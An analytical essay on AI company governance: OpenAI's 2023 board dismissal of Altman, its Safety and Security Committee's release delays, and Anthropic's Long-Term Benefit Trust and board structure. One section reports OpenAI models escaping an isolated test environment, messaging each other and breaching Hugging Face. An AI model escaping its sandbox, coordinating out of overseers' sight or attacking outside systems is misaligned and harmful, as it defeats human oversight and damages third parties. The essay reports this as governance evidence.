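Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive but did not regain his seat on the board until March 2024. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director.

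### Why the directors dismissed Altman

In their announcement, the directors wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this made it harder for them to do their job. They did not mention any model or release. Three days later, Shear wrote that they had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. 80,000 Hours, whose podcast covered OpenAI at the time, noted that basically everyone involved denied that the dispute was about moving faster or slower.

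Musk's lawsuit produced sworn accounts of the dispute. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs its competitor xAI, claimed that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves. At the 2026 trial, McCauley testified that Altman had fostered a culture of lying and deceit that spread to other leaders, and Toner testified that she had little trust in him. Murati's main concern was how Altman managed the company, which is consistent with her supplying evidence against him and then signing the letter demanding his return.

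Some of the complaints about candour did involve safety. McCauley testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo and had wrongly cited the company's legal department. Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits who testified for Musk, said that a board could not accept such conduct, but he was assuming that the lawyer's account was true (Piedmont Exedra reported his testimony).

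Zilis, who left the board before the dismissal, described a similar problem with a much bigger launch. She testified that the whole board had voiced extreme concern that OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 without telling it first (Field and Lopatto, 2026). Zilis has children with Musk, so she was not a neutral witness, but Toner had said publicly two years earlier that directors learned of the release from Twitter.

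Altman defended himself as an "honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). When Musk's lawyer told him that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*). The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026).

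The jury was deciding Musk's claims about the charity, not whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman. The closest thing to a ruling on the dismissal was an investigation by WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the new board. The firm interviewed former directors and executives and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 it concluded that trust had broken down and that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the report.

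The directors' main complaint was that they could not rely on what Altman told them. The dismissal was therefore not an attempt to stop a dangerous model, and it is more relevant to the view that the information a board receives matters more than the number of safety-minded directors on it.

### Why the votes were not enough

After the directors removed Altman and Brockman, the board had four members. When Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the four votes. They could have kept outvoting him as long as the company survived, so his switch was not why they lost.

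OpenAI's directors were about to lose the company's staff. Microsoft had offered the staff jobs, and many of them had money at stake because investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

Some of the pressure may have been the directors' own fault. They gave staff no examples of what Altman had done, didn't prepare Microsoft and replaced their interim chief executive within two days. Sutskever said in his deposition that the process had been rushed and the board was inexperienced. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. A majority that published its evidence and had a successor ready might have survived, though it would still have faced employees who stood to lose money.

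Employees who shared the directors' worries could still have signed the letter to keep the company from falling apart. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury she had understood at the time that Altman's return was the best way to prevent that.

OpenAI's staff revolted when the board dismissed their chief executive, but they might react differently if it postponed a model that had failed a safety test. They would keep their chief executive and could go on working. In July 2026 employees of several AI companies asked for ways to slow development, so staff pressure might even help directors who wanted a delay.

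### The committee's members and powers

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and gave it 90 days to make recommendations to the full board. Its original leaders were Taylor, D'Angelo, Altman and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive, according to OpenAI (2024). Altman was helping to lead a committee that was supposed to check the company he ran as chief executive.

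Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June. Zico Kolter followed in August. OpenAI introduced him as the director of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department and said he researches AI safety and how well models withstand attempts to make them misbehave. In September Altman and Taylor left the committee and Kolter became its chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. D'Angelo is the only director who voted to dismiss Altman and later sat on the committee.

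The committee gained outside backing in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and a 26% stake. Because the foundation is a charity, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the plan. California's Rob Bonta had investigated for a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), and both attorneys general demanded concessions before agreeing not to object.

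The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main conditions. The safety committee stays with the nonprofit and can require safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings, and must receive the information the company's directors get, including anything extra they get about safety. On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit alone appoints them. Within a year, the nonprofit also had to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board.

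These promises make the committee's power harder to remove than if it rested on an ordinary board resolution. The attorneys general could also intervene if the committee let OpenAI release a dangerous model for commercial reasons, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The committee has at least two outsiders with a legal reason to support it, whereas in 2023 the most powerful outsiders sided with the chief executive.

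OpenAI has not published the documents that define the committee's powers. Not For Private Gain (2026) describes the committee as having a right to approve the company's safety decisions, but it is unclear whether each release needs a vote in favour or goes ahead unless the committee votes to stop it. With four members present, two could block a release that needed approval, but they would need a third vote to halt one that did not.

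### What is known about the delays

Kolter said in a November 2025 interview that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until certain safeguards were in place. He would not say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential (O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*).

Six months later, he was more forthcoming as a witness in Musk's case, testifying that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, and this "wound up actually causing a delay". He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

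Kolter's testimony is the only direct public evidence of what the committee has done. It doesn't identify the models, the dates, the length of the delays or the safeguards the committee wanted. The two formal requests could therefore have delayed a major model for two months or two minor ones for a few days each.

The two committee requests in his testimony could have led to delays that OpenAI announced, but nothing public connects them. In July 2025, for example, Altman postponed a model that anyone would be able to download, saying that the company needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas.

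The lack of resistance makes it unclear whether the committee changed the executives' decision. The executives may have agreed that the models were not ready, in which case they might have waited anyway. Or they may have wanted to release the models on time but waited because they knew the committee could stop them, in which case the committee did change the decision.

Kolter was testifying under oath, but OpenAI was defending itself against the claim that it had abandoned its mission. His testimony that the committee had delayed models and that executives had cooperated helped that defence.

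Even so, two formal requests may be a lot by the standards of ordinary boards. The committee would have formally delayed 10% of the releases it reviewed if it had reviewed 20 by May 2026, and 2.5% if it had reviewed 80. The Israeli boards went against the chief executive in 2.5% of decisions. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which number of releases is closer, and counting requests that caused delays informally would raise either percentage.

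### An accident before any release

The power to halt releases does not prevent harm that a model causes during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Not For Private Gain describes the chances OpenAI had to stop the attack earlier. In May, staff noticed that copies of its models that were supposed to be working separately were leaving each other messages. Staff who investigated suspicious activity on 27 June traced it to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. When the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it, then resumed testing three days later. About 700 copies of the models later took part in the attack. OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face went public.

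None of this required a decision about a release. The committee's authority covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so it could have asked for stricter testing. But it is not known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

The committee may not have had enough people to investigate independently. Kolter told the court that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026), but they worked for the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, and as of September 2026 Not For Private Gain had found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grant-making organisation.

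In August, OpenAI decided that its Astra models might have a critical level of hacking ability, but it released a new model, Astra, in early September. Syzov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for the news site InternetUA, reports that the committee had the final say over that release, so it presumably approved. Kolter had made no public comment on the recent incidents, and OpenAI has not said what conditions, if any, the committee attached.

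Later that month OpenAI held back an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the concerns came from OpenAI's researchers and does not mention the committee. OpenAI had already paused training of its most advanced models, and its executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The committee may have contributed to the decision, but researchers, executives and political pressure could have caused the delay without it.

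### Two boards with almost the same directors

Critics of the restructuring object that the nonprofit cannot control the company if the same people run both. Until September 2026 the nonprofit had ten directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. Two of them, David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, had joined both boards in July, when the company was preparing to go public (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both banks are OpenAI customers.

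OpenAI met the condition about nonprofit-only directors on 9 September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board. The deadline was 28 October, a year after the restructuring. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sat on the company's board as well. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum and suggests that OpenAI timed the appointment to calm the uproar over its safety record.

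The overlap between the two boards matters most for the nonprofit's power to remove the company's directors. When all eleven members of the nonprofit's board are present, a majority is six, so Kolter and Christiano would need four colleagues who also sit on the company's board to vote against it. If most of the eleven are loyal to the company first, the power to remove its directors provides very little oversight.

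The overlap matters less on the safety committee, which Christiano also joined. If the previous four members have stayed, he and Kolter hold two of the five seats and need only one more vote to halt a release. Christiano's arrival helps less if releases need the committee's approval, because it adds a vote for caution but also raises the number needed to block a release from two (a tie among four members) to three.

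OpenAI's defenders can point out that on safety, the law gives directors the same duty on both boards, since even the company's directors may consider only the mission. Directors on both boards also know the business well, which should help them ask better questions. But a legal duty doesn't remove the temptation to underestimate a risk, and Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten directors in September had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

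Even on a completely separate board, a director loyal only to the nonprofit could have a financial reason to favour a quick release. Any gains would go to charity, but the nonprofit holds a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion and will receive more shares if the share price rises tenfold within 15 years.

All the directors except Altman and D'Angelo joined after Altman became chief executive in 2019. By the measure that Coles and colleagues used, this makes 82% of the nonprofit's board co-opted, slightly above the level at which they found that a chief executive's dismissal depended much less on performance. Christiano counts as co-opted too, although his seat helped OpenAI satisfy two attorneys general. They required a director who was not on the company's board, but that director did not have to be worried about AI, so OpenAI could have appointed another banker.

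OpenAI chose a director who had doubts about the company. On the day he joined, Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He added that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members and OpenAI's leaders took these issues.

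The rule that keeps Kolter and Christiano off the company's board also means that the two directors with the clearest records of working on AI safety cannot vote on its budgets, plans or executives' pay. Christiano, whom the OpenAI Foundation made an observer on that board, can only try to persuade the directors who can vote.

### A majority that lost and a committee that won delays

The idea of a critical mass does not explain either outcome well. In 2023 about half the board, well above a third, showed signs of being safety-minded, and they lost. When the committee obtained its delays, Kolter was the only one of its four members with a background in AI safety. The other three may have been just as willing to accept a commercial cost, since outward signs are a poor guide to that. But if none of them were, the committee obtained the delays with only one safety-minded director, well short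 of three.

Supporters of critical mass theory could reply that it is about winning over colleagues, and the four directors in 2023 didn't need to win over anyone on the board. They had to persuade employees and investors, and studies of women directors don't explain how to do that.

If a majority or a veto is enough for safety-minded directors to change decisions, they should have won in 2023, because they had the votes and no shareholder could remove them. They lost, so a majority was not sufficient. It was still necessary, because the four directors could not have dismissed Altman while the board had nine members if the other five had supported him. The safety committee is better evidence that a veto can replace a majority, but executives didn't challenge the committee on any of the occasions Kolter described, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what would happen if they did.

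Outside pressure is the explanation that best fits both episodes. Employees and Microsoft reversed the board majority's decision to dismiss Altman, and two attorneys general gave the committee powers that executives would find difficult to take away. But the comparison is uneven because the directors asked for very different things. Altman could accept a delayed model without permanent loss, but he could hardly accept his own dismissal. A full board that had asked only for short delays might have succeeded as easily as the committee did.

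In November 2026, Christiano said that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms until their security could prevent theft, which he thought would take months, possibly six to twelve. By then he put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year nearer 10% than 1%. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board, and he admitted that few people shared his view, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. A pause like that would cost OpenAI far more than a late release. For the committee to order one, Christiano would need at least two of the other four members to vote with him, and executives would have a much stronger reason to resist.

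## Anthropic: a board majority elected by a trust

Anthropic has given a group of outsiders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to elect four of its seven directors. If those four agreed that a model was dangerous, they could outvote the other three. But in early October 2026 one of the four seats was empty. That left the trust's directors with three of six votes, and the chief executive could break a tie.

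### How the trust works

The trust has seats for five trustees, who cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic. It owns one special share, which carries no right to profits but lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for selling shares to the public, the trust cannot vote on other matters put to shareholders generally.

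Trustees manage Anthropic's trust to achieve a purpose, whereas most trusts exist to benefit particular people, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust could then elect only one of five directors, but that number was due to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The trust's appointees became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined the board.

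Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, much as the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit did in 2023. Investors therefore cannot vote in a trustee who shares their priorities. But Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and the arrangement depends on whom those trustees and their successors choose. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes the law scholar Kevin Frazier calling it "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

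The prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can advise the board and executives, and they get advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples: handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and a transfer of most of the company's shares.

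Suppose the trustees learned on 20 February about the three failed runs. They could not postpone the 1 March release themselves. They would have nine days to get the board to vote for a delay, either by persuading the current directors or by replacing some of them. The power to choose directors is better suited to changing a company's course over several months than to stopping one release.

### An empty seat and a tie-breaking vote

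These were the seven seats on 7 October 2026, as loops lists them.

| Who elected the directors | Directors |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy |
| Holders of common shares | Dario Amodei (chief executive) and Daniela Amodei (president) |
| Holders of preferred shares, issued to investors | Yasmin Razavi |

The seat has been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest. By then, the directors elected by the trust had been a majority for about five weeks.

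Under the company charter in force that October, the chief executive broke any tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. He would presumably have a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but might not in a vote on releasing a model.

The effect of the empty seat depends on how the board breaks ties. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that each director elected by the trust has an 80% chance of wanting to delay the 1 March release, and each of the other three has a 20% chance. All the directors vote, and each decides independently.

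| | All seven seats filled | One trust seat empty, ordinary Delaware rule | One trust seat empty, chief executive breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a motion to delay passes | 63% | 29% | 35% |
| Chance that a motion to release fails | 63% | 71% | 35% |

A full board of seven cannot tie, so the wording of the motion makes no difference. With six directors, about 42% of votes end three to three. Under Delaware's ordinary rule, a tie would defeat a motion to approve the release. The chief executive's tie-breaking vote removes that protection, though it helps when the chief executive wants to wait. A chief executive more worried than the trust's directors could also use it against them.

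Even on a full board, if the other three directors all want to release the model, a delay passes only if all four of the trust's directors vote for it. If each has the same 80% chance of doing so, all four would vote for the delay only 41% of the time.

The trust could fill the empty seat. Anthropic's *Announcements* for 26 October to 10 November, when the company began marketing its shares to investors, list no new director. It is unclear whether the tie-break rule still applied after the company's stock market listing on 19 November. In October, loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again just before the listing, and that amendment could have kept or removed the rule.

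### Whom the trust has chosen

The trust can elect a director who is not safety-minded. Hastings, the lead independent director, co-founded Netflix; Liddell was an official in President Trump's White House; and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. None of them made a career in AI safety. They also count as co-opted, although the chief executive did not appoint them.

Anthropic emphasised Narasimhan's and Liddell's experience of running organisations. According to the company, Daniela Amodei praised Narasimhan when he joined for getting new technology to people "safely and at scale", and said Liddell had the judgement and experience the board needed as AI's effect on society grew. These are good reasons to expect competent questions from both men, but outsiders cannot tell from this praise how either would vote if she and her brother wanted a risky release.

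Both men sit on the board's safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that they were its only members when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October. Under Delaware's ordinary rules, a committee of two can act only if both members attend and agree, so one safety-minded member could raise a concern but could not get the committee to act on it without the other's agreement. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say over Anthropic's releases.

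Because the trust elects most of the board, the Nasdaq stock exchange treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having a fully independent nominating committee, which normally proposes candidates for the board. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. She cannot elect the trust's directors, but an executive now has a formal role in nominations, which most listed companies leave to independent directors.

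The trustees are mostly experts in running or advising institutions. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, leads the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke led the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026, belongs to a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security. The fifth seat was vacant later that month, according to Lichtenberg.

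Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". It had a stronger claim to be both in 2023, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was one of its first five trustees, but he left the following year. Anthropic's prospectus still lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees are supposed to have.

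Anthropic's reasons for the newer appointments concern other effects of AI. When Fontaine joined, it cited the growing overlap between AI and geopolitical risk. In announcing Bernanke's appointment, Daniela Amodei said his judgement would help the company anticipate how AI affects workers and economies (Anthropic, 2026).

The trustees' main job is to pick directors rather than inspect models, and people who have run large institutions may be good at judging who will stand up to a chief executive. Bernanke has also supervised banks, which hurt outsiders when they fail. But trustees who cannot judge whether three failures in 200 runs are alarming must rely on someone else's explanation. If that person works for Anthropic, the trust has the same information problem as the board.

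Trustees cannot own shares in Anthropic, but they can still hope for a job there, and a trustee who does has a reason not to annoy the executives. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026 and later stepped down to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to the company. Nothing suggests that he was lenient as a trustee, and Anthropic may simply have valued his experience with governments.

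### What the founders' votes cover

When Anthropic sold shares to the public, it also gave its seven co-founders a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. They hold it through a company they own together. KSL quotes Anthropic as saying it did this because the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each. Based on Lichtenberg's figures, that is roughly 10% of the company between them. If they voted those shares the same way as the special share, they would control at least 55% of the votes. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake in Anthropic, but this would not reduce the special share's 50.1% of the votes.

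Unlike Mark Zuckerberg, who can choose Meta's whole board, the founders can choose only the three directors the trust does not elect. If four trust-elected directors voted to delay a model, the founders could not use their special share to vote them out. They could replace Razavi, but that would not change the outcome.

The founders can also outvote all the other shareholders together, so an activist fund that wanted faster releases could not win three seats at Anthropic as Engine No. 1 did at ExxonMobil. If the founders are more worried about AI than public shareholders are, their votes make the company more cautious by helping the trust's directors resist pressure from investors. But the directors the founders elect can still argue for moving faster than the trust wants, if that is what the founders prefer.

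If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, their special share's votes split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares. The founders' share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date. After that, Anthropic would divide its directors into three groups with three-year terms, and only one group would be up for election each year. Companies used to adopt this system to resist takeovers, according to KSL. It would make any group of directors harder to remove, whether they were safety-minded or complacent.

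### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz claims that the founders and Anthropic's employees can together overrule the trust, which would make the trust's four seats less secure than they appear.

Employees other than the founders receive another special class of shares, Class E. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), from October, and the November amendment both summarise Class E's voting rights as covering only "certain limited matters". Those matters could include helping to overrule the trust, but the wording does not establish that they do. Popular AI describes the employees' votes as covering specified protections, and shares designed to protect the company's structure could just as easily make the trust harder to abolish.

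The charter in force before the listing had no provision for shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. loops presumed that any way of dissolving the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. The claim about founders and employees is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

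If it is correct, the trustees' power would depend on the people most likely to side with the founders in a crisis. OpenAI's staff had no votes, yet they forced out most of the directors who had dismissed Sam Altman. Anthropic's staff would have a formal vote and could also leave. But some of its senior employees worry about AI at least as much as its directors seem to, and they might refuse to help the founders remove a board that had delayed a dangerous model.

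### Whether the board or the trust has changed a decision

No publicly known case exists in which Anthropic's board or the trust overruled the executives, but that is weak evidence that it has never happened. Outsiders learned that OpenAI's committee had delayed models only because its chair had to testify in a lawsuit. Ellen Aprill, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, says it is hard to know how well a company is governed because it has to publish so little.

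The safety policy Anthropic had in 2025 left release decisions to executives, so directors may rarely get the chance to reject a release. Asked about the 2026 prospectus, Frazier said he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board on such questions.

The clearest recent example of Anthropic accepting a setback for the sake of caution came from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November 2026, he announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the longest stage of building it, by at least six weeks. Training would start in January, and Anthropic would use the delay to improve its security and alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

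The delay is better evidence of willingness to accept a commercial cost than a speech about risk would be. It was also somewhat surprising, because a month earlier Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did.

The delay is on record as the company's decision, and Amodei announced it, but the record does not show who first proposed it. He could have decided alone and informed the directors, or they could have pressed him for weeks until he agreed. Either way, he would have had a part in the decision as chief executive, a director and one of the seven founders.

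The delay is hard to call a case of overruling, because Amodei publicly defended it as his own view. Others had also been pressing for caution, including Jacob Coxon and the employees who signed the July letter.

The board or the trust would deserve some credit for the delay if directors or trustees had asked for it, or if Amodei had expected them to insist on it. Without evidence of either, the delay is a better indication of the chief executive's attitude to risk than of the number of safety-minded directors on the board.
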